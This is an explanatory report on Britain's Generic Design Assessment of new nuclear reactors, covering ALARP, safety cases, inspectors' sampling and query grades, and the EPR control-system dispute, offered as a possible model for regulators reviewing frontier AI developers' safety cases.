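# The UK's Generic Design Assessment of Nuclear Reactors as a Model for Reviewing Frontier AI Safety Cases

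## Who is responsible for reactor safety in Britain, and what a safety case is

Generic Design Assessment (GDA) is the process in which British regulators examine a new nuclear reactor design before anyone has permission to build it. The vendor, the company that sells the reactor, normally requests the assessment and pays for it. The vendor also writes the safety case that the regulators review, a body of documents in which it argues from evidence that the design is acceptably safe. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the safety regulator, states in its *Guidance to Requesting Parties on the Generic Design Assessment (GDA) process* (2024) that the first assessments began in 2007 and that four designs had completed the process by 2022. GDA's conclusions are not legally binding, and the process is voluntary, so a company may apply for a site licence without it.

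Some AI developers now write safety cases for their own models, which raises the practical question of whether a regulator can judge a novel technology from its developer's safety argument. The developer knows the technology better than anyone else but also has the most to gain from a favourable verdict. Britain's nuclear regulators have nearly twenty years of published reviews to learn from. Understanding those reviews requires some knowledge of the law behind them, which makes a reactor's operator responsible for its safety and mostly lets the operator choose how to achieve it.

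### Goals and fixed rules

Lawmakers can control a dangerous activity with prescriptive rules, which fix a specific limit or method. They can also set a goal, usually with a test of reasonableness, and leave the operator to work out how to meet it. British nuclear law does both, but its central duties are goals.

Britain has statutory limits on workers' radiation doses, but operators also have a goal-setting duty to reduce risk below those limits. For example, if maintenance workers receive half the permitted dose in a year, the operator has complied with the dose limit but must still consider whether thicker shielding or a quicker repair method would reduce the dose further. The operator must adopt any such measure unless its cost would be out of all proportion to the benefit.

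In mid-2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed to keep fixed limits on radiation exposure but drop its requirement that plants hold exposure "as low as is reasonably achievable", as reported by Frazin (2026) in *US moves to eliminate longtime radiation safety principle for nuclear power*. Supporters of the change called fixed limits less subjective and said the old principle had stifled the industry through excessive caution. Opponents replied that the principle makes plants take every possible measure to reduce exposure, and Frazin quoted a warning that doses could now climb to the limit without any sanction. The complaint about subjectivity is fair, since an operator under a goal-setting duty cannot be certain in advance what an inspector will find reasonable. But a goal still applies to a machine that nobody had imagined when Parliament passed the law, whereas a detailed rule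 about one kind of reactor may be useless for another.

### The licensee and the site licence

Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, nobody may install or operate a reactor without a site licence from ONR. The licence goes to one named company for one defined site, and the company cannot transfer it. ONR does not license the reactor design (Exley, 2024, *Regulatory Requirements to support new nuclear build*). The licensee has the primary legal responsibility for safety on the site.

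ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026) explains that each licence normally has 36 standard conditions, most of which set goals. Condition 23, for example, requires the licensee to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, but does not prescribe the form of the case. Other conditions let ONR set hold points, at which work stops until ONR consents to it continuing, so a licence alone does not permit the licensee to build a reactor. The first major hold point usually comes when the licensee wants to pour concrete for the part of the plant that contains the reactor, and ONR consents only after assessing a safety case for that site.

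### As low as reasonably practicable

The most important goal comes from the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which requires employers to protect their employees (section 2) and anyone else their work may endanger (section 3) "so far as is reasonably practicable". The industry usually says that risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

The usual meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). An employer may decline a further safety measure only if the money, time or trouble it requires would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, an October 2025 guide for inspectors, puts the test as two questions for the operator: what more could you do to reduce the risk, and why shouldn't you do it? ONR does not accept "we can't afford it" as an answer, and it holds rich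 and poor operators to the same standard.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an accident has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year and would cause £10 billion of harm, counting deaths, clean-up and economic damage. The expected loss is £100,000 a year. A backup pump would halve the chance of the accident, a benefit of £50,000 a year, or £3 million over a 60-year plant life before discounting. The pump costs £20 million, nearly seven times the benefit, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would lead the operator to leave it out. Under ALARP, the operator can leave it out only by showing that this cost is *grossly* disproportionate to the benefit, and there is no definitive legal guidance on where gross disproportion begins.

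The figures in common use come from the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor. John Locke, a former director general of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), suggested a factor of up to three for risks to workers, about two for low risks to the public, and around ten for higher ones. In the example, a factor of two lets the operator refuse the pump because it costs more than £6 million, but a factor of ten raises the threshold to £30 million, and the operator must fit it. The result therefore depends on a judgement about how serious the risk is, and uncertain estimates of accident frequency and harm make it even less certain. For reasons like these, ONR treats the ALARP test as mainly qualitative and does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as the whole argument.

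ONR has nine numerical targets for risk, each with an upper level, above which the risk is "unacceptable", and a lower level, below which it is "broadly acceptable". Inspectors use the targets to decide where to focus their time, but the targets do not define compliance. An operator whose risk is below the lower level is still legally required to make any reasonably practicable improvement, though ONR will not usually press for it.

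According to *Application of ALARP and BAT in nuclear industry*, a statement of principles from the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, operators in most cases show that risks are ALARP by applying established relevant good practice and standards, without needing the arithmetic. Relevant good practice means the controls that have typically been enough in similar circumstances, which may not be the best available. Formally approved codes of practice carry the most weight, followed by regulators' published guidance, then other written standards, then well-established unwritten practices in an industry.

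Relevant good practice is a regulator's working concept that does not appear in statute, as ONR repeated in a 2026 policy described in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026). An operator may do something else if it can show an equivalent result. The concept relies on comparison with similar cases, and ONR concedes that it is less helpful for novel or unusual ones, where it is usually only a starting point for a more detailed demonstration. The regulator therefore has to rely more on the developer's own reasoning when a reactor is the first of its kind, even though there is less experience to check that reasoning against.

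### The safety case

That reasoning goes into the safety case. ONR's *Safety cases*, the guide that inspectors have used since June 2026, defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that justifies nuclear safety at each stage of an installation's life. ONR expects readers to be able to follow it from claims, through arguments, to evidence. A claim is an assertion about safety, an argument is the reasoning that makes the claim credible, and evidence is the tests, calculations and records that support the argument.

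Shutdown makes a simple illustration. A vendor might claim that the plant can always stop the nuclear chain reaction and keep it stopped, in normal operation and after any fault that the design is meant to withstand. Two narrower claims could support this one:

- The control rods, which absorb neutrons, fall fully into the core within the few seconds that the accident analysis allows.
- If the rods fail, a separate system can stop the reaction by injecting water that contains boron, another neutron absorber.

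The vendor might argue that electromagnets hold the rods above the core, so the rods fall into it if the power fails, and that there are enough rods to stop the reaction even if the most effective one sticks. It would argue that the boron system shares no power supply, pump or control signal with the rods, so no single failure can disable both. The evidence would include timed drop tests, core calculations, reports validating the computer codes used for those calculations, and operating records from earlier plants.

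An inspector can accept all of those tests and still reject the case. The engineers may have timed the rods in straight guide tubes, when an earthquake could bend the tubes, or one computer may send the signal to both systems. Either way, the evidence would be sound but the argument would have a gap, so good test results alone do not make a safety case. A sound case also includes instructions for the operator, which here would include a maximum drop time for the rods and a schedule for checking it throughout the life of the plant.

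A real safety case fills many documents. An overall safety report usually sits at the top, with more detailed reports on design and operation below it and the test data and records at the bottom. ONR does not prescribe a layout or notation, and it tells inspectors not to insist on one. Early in design, a case consists largely of intentions, claims and principles, and the arguments and evidence should be complete by the time the plant operates. Anyone who reviews a design before construction is therefore judging, in part, whether the remaining evidence is likely to be produced and to match what the vendor expects.

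ONR also wants the safety case's owner to identify its weak points, including any significant optimism or uncertainty, and to avoid compounding pessimistic assumptions. The owner may use AI to draft or analyse parts of the case, but must be open about this and check the result.

None of this guarantees that a safety case will be honest or useful. The same guide has an appendix on the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006 with 14 people on board, whose safety case had missed the fire hazard that destroyed it. In the nuclear industry, the more usual problem is excessive length. A government taskforce found in November 2025 that safety cases had grown in volume and complexity, in a system with more process than the risks warranted, according to Innovation News Network's *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026), an article in which ONR sets out its response. When ONR replaced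 two older guides with the current one, it said in *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) that it wanted safety cases to go back to being practical documents for running a plant, "rather than documents produced primarily to satisfy regulatory process". A regulator that asks developers for written arguments has to deal with both missed hazards and documents that nobody at the plant reads.

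### Who does what

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) regulates nuclear safety and security in Great Britain. It became an independent statutory corporation on 1 April 2014. Before that, its parent body was the Health and Safety Executive, or HSE (ONR, 2019), so papers from the early design assessments often carry HSE's name.

The Environment Agency regulates radioactive waste and discharges in England. Natural Resources Wales does the same in Wales, and joins a GDA when someone is likely to propose the design for a Welsh site. Their counterpart to ALARP is "best available techniques", which operators use to keep the public's exposure to radiation from waste disposal as low as reasonably achievable. During a GDA, the vendor submits a separate environment case to show that its design uses these techniques, as set out in the Environment Agency's *New nuclear power plants*.

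In a GDA, the vendor, alone or with partners, is called the requesting party. It writes a *generic* safety case, which assumes a typical site because nobody has chosen a real one yet. Foreign vendors often start with documents they wrote for another country's regulator, and ONR expects the biggest gaps in these to concern British security requirements and the demonstration that risks are ALARP. An American or Japanese vendor may have shown that it complied with every rule at home without ever having to explain why it did not do more to reduce risk.

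GDA is odd in that the regulators spend years questioning a company that usually will not be legally responsible for the finished reactor. The future licensee, which will be responsible, may not exist yet. Once it does, it must turn a generic safety case written by others into one for its own site, and by then it must understand the case well enough to run a plant by it.

### The inspectors' principles

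Inspectors use ONR's Safety Assessment Principles to judge these cases consistently. ONR consulted on a new edition between July and September 2026 and expected to publish the final text in December, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026). The draft, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), opens with eight fundamental principles that closely follow legal and international obligations. The first gives whoever runs the facility the prime responsibility for safety, which ONR adds that a licensee cannot delegate. Most of the rest of the draft is advice on what a good case normally contains, on subjects from earthquakes to decommissioning, and it uses "should" rather than "must".

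ONR warns that the principles are not sufficient as design standards, and it leaves each inspector to decide which of them apply to the facility in question. An overall balance of safety takes priority over rigidly satisfying every principle. A developer may also depart from the principles if it can persuade the inspector that the safety outcome is equivalent, which matters a good deal to the vendor of an unusual reactor.

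### Frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Several developers of these models have adopted safety frameworks, also called safety protocols, which are their own written rules for assessing and limiting their models' risks. Reviewers of frontier models and new reactors both face first-of-a-kind claims. A new reactor has no operating record yet, and a new model may be able to do things its predecessors could not, so tests of earlier models settle only part of the question. In both fields the developer holds most of the evidence, and established practice only partly fits the new case. Reactor inspectors can at least draw on decades of experience with steel, pumps and neutron physics from other plants, whereas AI reviewers have much less comparable experience.

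## Setting up the process, 2006–2009: staged review and graded questions

Before GDA, British regulators examined a reactor design in detail only as part of a proposal to build it on a particular site. Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor on the Suffolk coast, was reviewed this way. Its public inquiry ran from January 1983 to March 1985. The inquiry's inspector, Sir Frank Layfield, had to consider the design's safety as well as the station's cost, the need for it and its effect on the area, while the nuclear inspectorate had not finished its own assessment. The government published Layfield's report in January 1987, and the station first supplied electricity in 1995.

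The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) began developing an alternative in 2005, according to its March 2008 *Public Report on the Generic Design Assessment of New Nuclear Reactor Designs*. It sent an outline to the Department of Trade and Industry in June 2006, during the government's Energy Review, and the government then asked for a full version. HSE wanted enough time to deal with technical problems before any planning inquiry about a site, and separately from it. The regulators published their first guidance in January 2007. The Engineer's *Nuclear safety guidance published* reports their argument that early scrutiny would focus their effort where it had the most influence.

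Money was part of the argument too. Changing a design is cheap while it is still a drawing, but expensive once a factory has forged the part or a contractor has poured the concrete. A company that plans several identical stations also gains if regulators examine the common design only once.

The drawback of starting early is that the design is unfinished. The Health and Safety Executive and Environment Agency's *Guidance on the Management of GDA Outcomes* (2010) acknowledged that vendors did not have full design details when GDA started and would still not have them when it ended. The safety case therefore had to set limits that the later, more detailed design would stay within. For example, a vendor that had not yet chosen a pump's manufacturer could still state how much water the pump must deliver and how reliably. Regulators could then check the real pump against that specification.

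### Four designs, then two

In May 2007 the government invited companies to propose designs. Four vendors had applied by the deadline of 22 June, according to World Nuclear News' *Areva, British Energy move for new UK nuclear*, while Mitsubishi Heavy Industries had enquired but gone no further. The four designs were:

- the UK EPR, a pressurised water reactor of about 1,600 megawatts from the French companies EDF and AREVA
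- the AP1000, a pressurised water reactor of 1,100 megawatts from the American company Westinghouse
- the ESBWR, a boiling water reactor of 1,550 megawatts from GE-Hitachi
- the ACR-1000, from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited.

HSE opened talks with the four vendors after the government advised that each design had potential support from industry. The electricity companies E.ON and British Energy supported the AP1000, for example, and the government planned to shortlist three of the designs, according to World Nuclear News' *Stage set for UK reactor evaluation*.

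The shortlist proved unnecessary. In March 2008 HSE announced that it had found no shortfall that would rule out any of the four designs, and in April Atomic Energy of Canada withdrew the ACR-1000. In September, three months into the next step, GE-Hitachi asked the regulators to suspend work on the ESBWR, and the design did not return to the process. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Summary of the detailed design assessment of the Electricité de France SA* (2011) records both departures as the vendors' decisions and gives no reason for either. Neither design had failed an assessment, so the drop from four designs to two is not evidence that the early steps were demanding.

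### The four steps

GDA originally had four steps, which regulators have since reorganised into three. The table shows how they worked for the EPR.

| Step | What the vendor provided | What inspectors judged | What regulators published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Preparation (July–August 2007) | An agreement to pay the regulators' costs, and plans for its submissions | Whether the vendor understood the process and its requirements | A short statement that the step was complete |
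| 2. Fundamental safety overview (August 2007–March 2008) | A preliminary safety report | Whether the safety claims were complete and reasonable, and whether anything ruled the design out | A summary and seven topic reports |
| 3. Overall design review (June 2008–November 2009) | A more detailed pre-construction safety report | The arguments behind the claims, mostly system by system | A summary and 15 topic reports |
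| 4. Detailed assessment (November 2009–December 2011) | The remaining evidence, and arrangements for carrying the safety case into construction and operation | Samples of the detailed evidence | A summary and 17 topic reports |

Steps 2, 3 and 4 correspond roughly to the claims, arguments and evidence of a safety case. At Step 2 the vendor had to describe its design philosophy, safety criteria and method for showing that risks were as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). It also had to identify any novel features, departures from international good practice and important information that was still missing. The Health and Safety Executive asked the International Atomic Energy Agency to compare all four designs with the agency's standards. The agency found no fundamental safety problem with the EPR, but recommended further work, particularly on its novel or complex parts.

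A design could pass Step 2 with its hardest questions still open. For example, HSE judged whether EDF and AREVA had an adequate *approach* to ALARP, but left until later the question of whether the resulting design's risks were ALARP. The vendors estimated the chance of reactor core damage at about one in a million per year. HSE took this as a strong indication that the design would meet its numerical targets, but postponed examining the uncertainties in the estimate.

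HSE treated the EPR's one novel system, the core catcher, in the same way. The core catcher is a structure beneath the reactor that would spread out and cool molten fuel if it escaped the reactor vessel. HSE saw significant merits in the idea but expected the vendors to find it hard to support with enough confidence. It let the design proceed and planned to return to the core catcher in Steps 3 and 4.

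In 2008 HSE expected the whole process to take about three and a half years, but the first four steps alone took more than four years. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attributed the delay partly to a shortage of staff early on, when it was spreading its staff across several designs. It also had difficulty getting vendors to understand what a British safety case required. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, ONR held back its conclusions for several more months to see what lessons would emerge.

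### How inspectors choose what to read

EDF and AREVA submitted more than 3,500 documents on the EPR. Inspectors reviewed the main claims across the whole design, then followed selected parts of the case down to the detailed evidence, without trying to check every calculation.

ONR tells vendors that it samples mainly in areas of high safety significance, because a weakness there could be very serious. It may also look at less significant areas, or places where the risks seem least well controlled. Each group of EPR specialists wrote its own plan. The internal hazards team, which covered dangers such as fires and floods inside the plant, took what ONR called deep slices through the evidence on several subjects, including hydrogen generation.

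The first assessments had 15 technical topics plus security, and ONR now normally expects to cover 22. They range from fuel, civil engineering and reactor chemistry to human factors, the study of how people will operate and maintain the plant. Inspectors examine some topics in more depth than others, but the regulators will not accept a design unless they have had enough information to assess every relevant topic. They call an assessment "meaningful" if it meets this condition and is thorough enough to support a judgement.

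Inspectors may also commission confirmatory analysis, in which they or their contractors independently repeat a selected calculation. For example, if a vendor has calculated how hot the fuel would become after a large pipe broke, a contractor could model the same accident with a different computer code. A large disagreement would show that at least one model needed checking. Agreement would be reassuring, but less so if both teams had used the same mistaken figure from the vendor's documents. ONR does not use its own analysis to fill gaps in the vendor's, since the vendor still has to make the case.

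ONR hired 31 contractors for this kind of work during the first assessments, under more than 150 contracts worth about £15 million in total. Roughly half of that money was spent on the EPR. The contractors gave advice but made no regulatory decisions, and the vendors paid for the contractors' work through the charges ONR recovered.

ONR also drew on the expertise of foreign regulators. France and Finland were already building EPRs, and ONR held around 70 meetings with overseas regulators during Step 4. It could use their findings but could not simply adopt their approvals, because British law required a different demonstration of safety and international conventions make each country responsible for its own decisions.

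#### What a sample can miss

The main weakness of sampling is that it is much worse at finding an isolated mistake than one the vendor has repeated. Suppose that inspectors choose one in ten of 3,500 documents at random and find any error in the ones they read. If only one document contains a serious error, they have a 90% chance of missing it. If the vendor has made the same error in 30 documents, the chance of missing all 30 is 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4%. Real inspectors choose documents by importance, which improves their chances where an error would do the most harm and reduces them elsewhere, but they are still much more likely to miss an isolated mistake than a repeated one. ONR says sampling is meant to improve efficiency and reveal generic weaknesses in the safety case.

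A sample of the vendor's documents also cannot include an analysis that the vendor never wrote. *Lessons Learnt from the UK Generic Design Assessment Process*, a 2017 paper by four ONR specialists (Jones, Moscrop and colleagues), reports that vendors' lists of possible faults tended not to be comprehensive enough for Britain. Vendors often left out faults that begin while the reactor is shut down, accidents in the pool that holds used fuel, and software failures that affect several supposedly separate safety systems at once. Inspectors could notice these gaps because they knew from other plants what a complete list should contain, but that knowledge is less useful when a design can fail in a way nobody has seen before.

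Inspectors sample the safety case and leave much of it unread, so they need some reason to trust the rest, such as the way the vendor produces its documents. HSE and the Environment Agency visited the EDF and AREVA offices in France with an inspector from the French regulator. They found that staff from one company wrote the safety documents and staff from the other reviewed them, while Rolls-Royce carried out an independent safety assessment. HSE considered this a high level of scrutiny. Good review makes errors less likely throughout a safety case, but it cannot prove that any particular unread document is correct.

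### Queries, Observations and Issues

When inspectors find something unclear or unsatisfactory, they send the vendor a formal question in one of three grades:

- A Regulatory Query asks for clarification or more information. It need not imply a fault. In the first assessments regulators called it a Technical Query.
- A Regulatory Observation identifies a potential shortfall that requires new work from the vendor. It comes with one or more actions describing what the regulators expect.
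- A Regulatory Issue identifies a serious shortfall that could prevent the regulators from accepting the design. It also comes with actions.

The regulators asked EDF and AREVA more than 1,600 formal technical questions about the EPR. If a vendor does not answer a Query satisfactorily, regulators can escalate it to an Observation or an Issue. They can also start at a higher grade if the problem is serious enough. The grades let a vendor distinguish a missing reference from a possible design fault, and they give the regulators a record of what remains unresolved.

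Under the current guidance, a vendor must answer each Observation or Issue with a resolution plan. The plan sets out the work the vendor intends to do, how long it will take and which safety documents will need updating. The regulators check that the plan deals with the whole problem, but the vendor may later choose another solution that works just as well. The Observation or Issue stays open while the vendor does the work and inspectors assess the result.

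Jones and colleagues point out that regulators in GDA give vendors technical advice and do not exercise their legal powers. The regulators cannot order EDF to change a generic design as they could order a licensee to change something on its site. They have leverage because the vendor wants its design accepted, and an unresolved Issue can prevent that.

At first, outsiders could see only part of this exchange. The regulators published their assessment reports and the two Issues they raised on the EPR, one about information the Environment Agency needed and the other about the reactor's control systems. They did not publish Observations, because when GDA began they had judged it neither appropriate nor necessary, and because staff would have had to spend time checking each document for commercial and security secrets. According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *UK European Pressurised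 Reactor™ (UK EPR)*, they changed the policy after reviewing the first assessments. Starting with the next design, the ABWR, they published every Observation with the vendor's resolution plan.

Readers therefore cannot follow the EPR's Observations one by one, but the published reports show how a single concern developed. It involved large metal components that must never break apart, especially the reactor pressure vessel, the thick steel container around the core. A plant can have spare pumps but only one vessel, so the designer has to show that such a failure is so unlikely that the plant needs no protection against it.

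In the documents it assessed at Step 2, HSE found that EDF and AREVA had implied this about the vessel without claiming it. They had made the claim explicitly for some pipes, under the name "break preclusion". HSE accepted the overview in March 2008 but wanted an explicit list of every such component in the later steps. It also expected to ask about the steel in the main vessels and a weld around the reactor vessel, level with the middle of the core.

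The subject was still open at the end of Step 4. ONR's 2011 list of unresolved matters included "Avoidance of Fracture" and the evidence for break preclusion in certain components. EDF and AREVA supplied a resolution plan for each. The regulators had to be satisfied on every listed matter before giving the design full acceptance, which they did in December 2012, nearly five years after HSE first raised the subject in public.

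### Fixing what is under review

Engineers continue to improve a reactor's design while regulators assess it, so inspectors could approve a calculation for a cooling system that the vendor has already redesigned. To prevent this, GDA requires a design reference, a list of all the documents that define the design under assessment. The vendor freezes this list at an agreed date, called the design reference point. For the EPR, this was the end of 2008.

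The vendor can still change the design after that date, but only through a formal procedure. The vendor grades each proposed change by its possible effect on safety, security or the environment, puts it before a committee and tells the regulators about the more significant changes. The regulators then decide whether to include these in the assessment. They are wary of late changes, which can undermine work they have already finished.

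During Step 4 the regulators agreed to 16 changes to the EPR, ten of which came from their own challenges. One made the emergency boron system start automatically if a main steam pipe broke. Such a break can cool the water in the reactor so quickly that the nuclear reaction speeds up, and the boron slows it again. Another improved how builders would fix the containment's steel lining to its concrete base. Other changes came from experience with EPR projects abroad.

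A second document, the master submission list, records the current version of everything the vendor has submitted. The safety case changes as the vendor answers questions, so inspectors need to know which version of a report supports which claim. Near the end of GDA, the vendor makes the design reference, the safety case and the list consistent, and the regulators' decision applies to that set. For the EPR, the vendors supplied the final list in November 2011, a month before ONR announced its conclusions.

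#### A site that does not exist yet

The safety case also needs assumptions about the reactor's site. The vendor describes a generic site envelope, a range of conditions that includes earthquakes, extreme weather and the surrounding population. ONR prefers an envelope broad enough to cover the reactor's potential sites.

Suppose a vendor shows that its cooling equipment works in air temperatures up to 40°C. An operator could rely on that analysis at a site where the highest credible temperature is 38°C, but would need new analysis, and perhaps larger equipment, at a site where it is 43°C. A vendor may use the conditions of one real site instead, but ONR would then have to check whether its conclusions held anywhere else.

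GDA leaves out parts of a station that vary greatly from site to site. The EPR assessment excluded the sea wall and the building for the cooling-water pumps. It also excluded details that the vendors or a future operator had yet to settle, such as the maintenance schedule and the emergency operating procedures. Finally, it excluded mixed-oxide fuel, which contains recycled plutonium. EDF and AREVA had originally described a core that could take up to half its fuel in this form, but Britain had no plans to use it in new reactors.

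### The Environment Agency and the public

The Environment Agency assesses the design at the same time as ONR. Vendors deal with the two through a joint office, and both regulators use the same three grades of question. The agency is mainly concerned with the radioactive waste the plant will produce during normal operation and decommissioning.

The vendor has to estimate the type and quantity of this waste, and how any radioactive gas or liquid that the plant releases would affect people. It must also show that the design uses the best available techniques to prevent or minimise the waste. One technique is to choose metals that contain less cobalt, which can become intensely radioactive when neutrons strike it. The EPR's designers did this to make decommissioning easier.

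Some waste will need permanent disposal, possibly long after the reactor has closed. The Environment Agency now expects vendors to consult Nuclear Waste Services, the public body responsible for disposal, from the first step. The agency wants to know early whether a new reactor would produce waste that nobody can dispose of.

The Environment Agency consults the public on its preliminary conclusions before it makes a decision. It held its first such consultation between May and September 2010. ONR does not hold a similar consultation on its findings. The vendor publishes its safety and environmental documents online, leaving out commercial and security secrets, and must reply to relevant comments. Both regulators also consider the comments people send to the vendor.

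EDF and AREVA opened their website in September 2007 and had 30 days to answer each comment. The regulators advertised the process with leaflets in public libraries and letters to every member of Parliament. People asked, for example, whether the EPR could withstand a deliberate high-speed aircraft crash and how many years of radioactive waste the site could store.

Few people took part in the comments process. The Office for Nuclear Regulation counted 130 comments across Steps 2 to 4, of which only 65 were about the designs, 29 were about the process, and 36 fell outside its scope. The regulators asked more than 1,600 technical questions about the EPR alone. Publishing the case allowed independent experts to check it, but the comments supplied very little of the technical scrutiny.

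The limits on useful comments may have contributed. GDA does not consider whether Britain should have nuclear power or where stations should go, and the vendor of a later design, the HPR1000, treated comments on either subject as out of scope (UK HPR1000's *The GDA process*).

### The two statements of acceptance

If ONR is satisfied at the end of a full GDA, it issues a Design Acceptance Confirmation (DAC). The DAC means ONR is confident, based on the generic safety case, that an operator could build and run the design safely and securely in Britain on a site within the generic envelope. The Environment Agency's equivalent is a Statement of Design Acceptability (SoDA), which gives its view on whether the design could qualify for environmental permits. The SoDA covers radioactive waste and, where relevant, matters such as water taken from rivers and emissions from auxiliary boilers.

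The regulators may also refuse acceptance, or grant interim acceptance if they are largely satisfied and the vendor has a credible plan for each remaining problem. HSE originally expected to attach exceptions or exclusions to a DAC. In June 2010, a year before it expected to finish the first assessments, it published the arrangements for interim acceptance instead.

Both statements last for ten years, the same interval at which nuclear operators review the safety of existing plants. Neither gives permission to build. They are useful to a future operator because the Health and Safety Executive and Environment Agency committed in the 2010 guidance not to reassess the accepted parts of the safety case for a particular site, unless the vendor or operator made a significant change that affected those parts.

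## The EPR's control systems, 2007–2012: a serious objection and how it was resolved

The regulators raised only one Regulatory Issue about the EPR's safety, and it concerned the computers that would run the reactor and shut it down in an emergency. EDF and AREVA relied on two computer systems to back each other up. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) doubted that the two were separate enough and thought the vendors claimed too much reliability for both. The vendors eventually added a third, non-computerised system, which the French version of the reactor does not have.

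### Two computer systems

A nuclear power station has control systems for normal operation and protection systems for when something goes wrong. A control system might adjust a valve to keep the water in a steam generator at the right level. If the level keeps falling anyway, the protection system stops the nuclear reaction and starts the emergency pumps.

The EPR's main protection system ran on the Teleperm XS computer platform. Most of the normal controls ran on a second platform, Siemens's SPPA-T2000, which could also shut down the reactor if the first platform failed. According to HSE's *Step 3 Control and Instrumentation Assessment*, the vendors wanted HSE to assess the control design of Flamanville 3, the EPR that EDF was building in Normandy.

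Engineers express the reliability of a protection system as its chance of failing when the plant needs it. EDF and AREVA put this at 1 in 100,000 for Teleperm XS and 1 in 10,000 for the Siemens platform. Multiplying these figures gives a one-in-a-billion chance that both fail on the same occasion, but the calculation is valid only if the failures are independent.

### What HSE objected to

HSE discussed its concerns with the vendors in January 2009. It put them in writing on 16 April in *UK EPR Control and Instrumentation (C&I) Architecture Regulatory Issue RI-UKEPR-002* (2009), warning that the problem could prevent the design from passing GDA.

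One objection was to the figures themselves, which HSE expected to be "very difficult if not impossible to substantiate". Nuclear standards and guidance, including advice written for the French regulator, normally limited the claim for a computer-based protection system to 1 in 10,000. The claim for Teleperm XS was ten times better than that, and the claim for the Siemens platform was at the limit even though, as far as HSE knew, its developers had not followed the nuclear standards for protection systems.

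Simple statistics show why such a limit is sensible. A system that fails once in 10,000 demands has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 random tests in a row, so passing them all is weak evidence that a system fails less often than that. To be 99% confident that the failure rate is no worse than 1 in 10,000, engineers need about 46,000 consecutive successes. The same confidence takes about 460,000 for a rate of 1 in 100,000 and 4.6 billion for 1 in a billion. The tests must also resemble the emergencies that the system will face, and nobody can be sure of having thought of them all.

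HSE compared the EPR with Sizewell B, whose designers had claimed a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 for its computerised protection system, and 1 in 10 million for that system combined with a second one built from simpler hardware. EDF and AREVA were claiming a combined probability 100 times lower, although both of the EPR's systems were computerised.

HSE also objected to the connections between the systems. British regulators sort safety equipment into classes by importance, and Class 1, the most important, must meet the strictest standards. In Britain, a Class 1 system usually sends information to lower-class systems but receives none from them. But the EPR's lower-class computers could send instructions to its Class 1 protection system, including "permissives", signals that allow operators to block or enable an automatic safety action. Operators may need to block an action while starting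 up the reactor, for instance, but a faulty computer could send the same signal at the wrong time and disable a protection the plant needed.

A related weakness was in the control room, which had no Class 1 displays or manual controls. An operator's command to shut down the reactor appeared to pass through a Class 3 system. HSE noted that the Finnish and American versions of the EPR had a Class 1 display.

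The vendors could not solve the problem just by claiming lower reliability for the computers. They had studied how more modest figures would change their risk estimates. HSE concluded from this study that believable figures would probably push the whole plant's estimated risk close to, or past, the upper levels of HSE's numerical targets.

HSE made its preference for a hardware backup fairly clear, though it did not order a particular solution. It asked the vendors to examine whether such a backup was reasonably practicable, and pointed out that Sizewell B, the AP1000 and Olkiluoto 3 (the EPR under construction in Finland) all had one. Because Olkiluoto 3 was also an EPR, EDF and AREVA would struggle to argue that the British version could not have a hardware backup.

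### Why independence matters so much

Suppose that two protection systems each fail once in 10,000 demands. If their failures are independent, both will fail on the same demand once in 100 million demands. But if 1% of each system's failures have a cause that also disables the other, the chance of losing both is about 1% of 1 in 10,000, or one in a million, which is 100 times higher.

Improving the two systems can help less than adding a third. If engineers make each system ten times more reliable, but 1% of the remaining failures are still shared, the chance of losing both falls from one in a million to about 1 in 10 million. If the improved systems were independent, it would be 1 in 10 billion. Adding a fairly crude third system that fails once in 1,000 demands to the original two would reduce the chance of losing all three to one in a billion, as long as the third system does not share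 the same weaknesses.

Two computer systems can fail together because, for example, their programmers worked from the same mistaken specification, both contain the same chip, or one air-conditioning failure overheats both sets of cabinets. Copying a system does not protect against a software mistake, because every copy contains it. Nobody could measure what fraction of failures the EPR's two platforms would share, since failures of both at once would be far too rare to count. HSE therefore had to judge it from the design. It saw many connections between the platforms, and the same company had originally developed both.

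### The joint statement of November 2009

HSE sent a copy of its letter to the French regulator, ASN, and planned to share it with the Finnish regulator, STUK, and others. HSE, ASN and STUK were all assessing versions of the EPR and had found similar problems. On 2 November 2009 they published the *Joint Regulatory Position Statement on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor* (ASN, 2009).

The three regulators agreed that a safety system should not fail together with the control system whose failures it guards against. They said the original EPR design violated this principle because it had too many connections between the two kinds of system, and the connections were too complex. They had asked for improvements, and AREVA and the electricity companies had agreed to change the design.

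The regulators expected the solutions to be similar but not necessarily identical. The backup for the safety systems, for example, might differ between countries, but they said every solution would provide an equally high level of safety. The Multinational Design Evaluation Programme's *Design Specific Common Position EPR No1* (2010), issued that December by a wider group of regulators, built on the earlier statement.

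The statement is good evidence that the objection was sound, since three regulators with different legal systems had each reached it in their own assessments. It is much weaker evidence for the British remedy, because the regulators had deliberately left the choice of remedy to each country.

### The third system

By the time of the joint statement, EDF and AREVA had promised HSE a non-computerised backup and lower reliability claims for both computer platforms. The table uses the figures in HSE's Step 3 assessment. The last row is a simple multiplication that assumes complete independence.

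| System | Original chance of failure on demand | Revised chance of failure on demand |
|---|---|---|
| Teleperm XS | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Siemens SPPA-T2000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Non-computerised backup | Not in the design | 1 in 1,000 |
| All systems together | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

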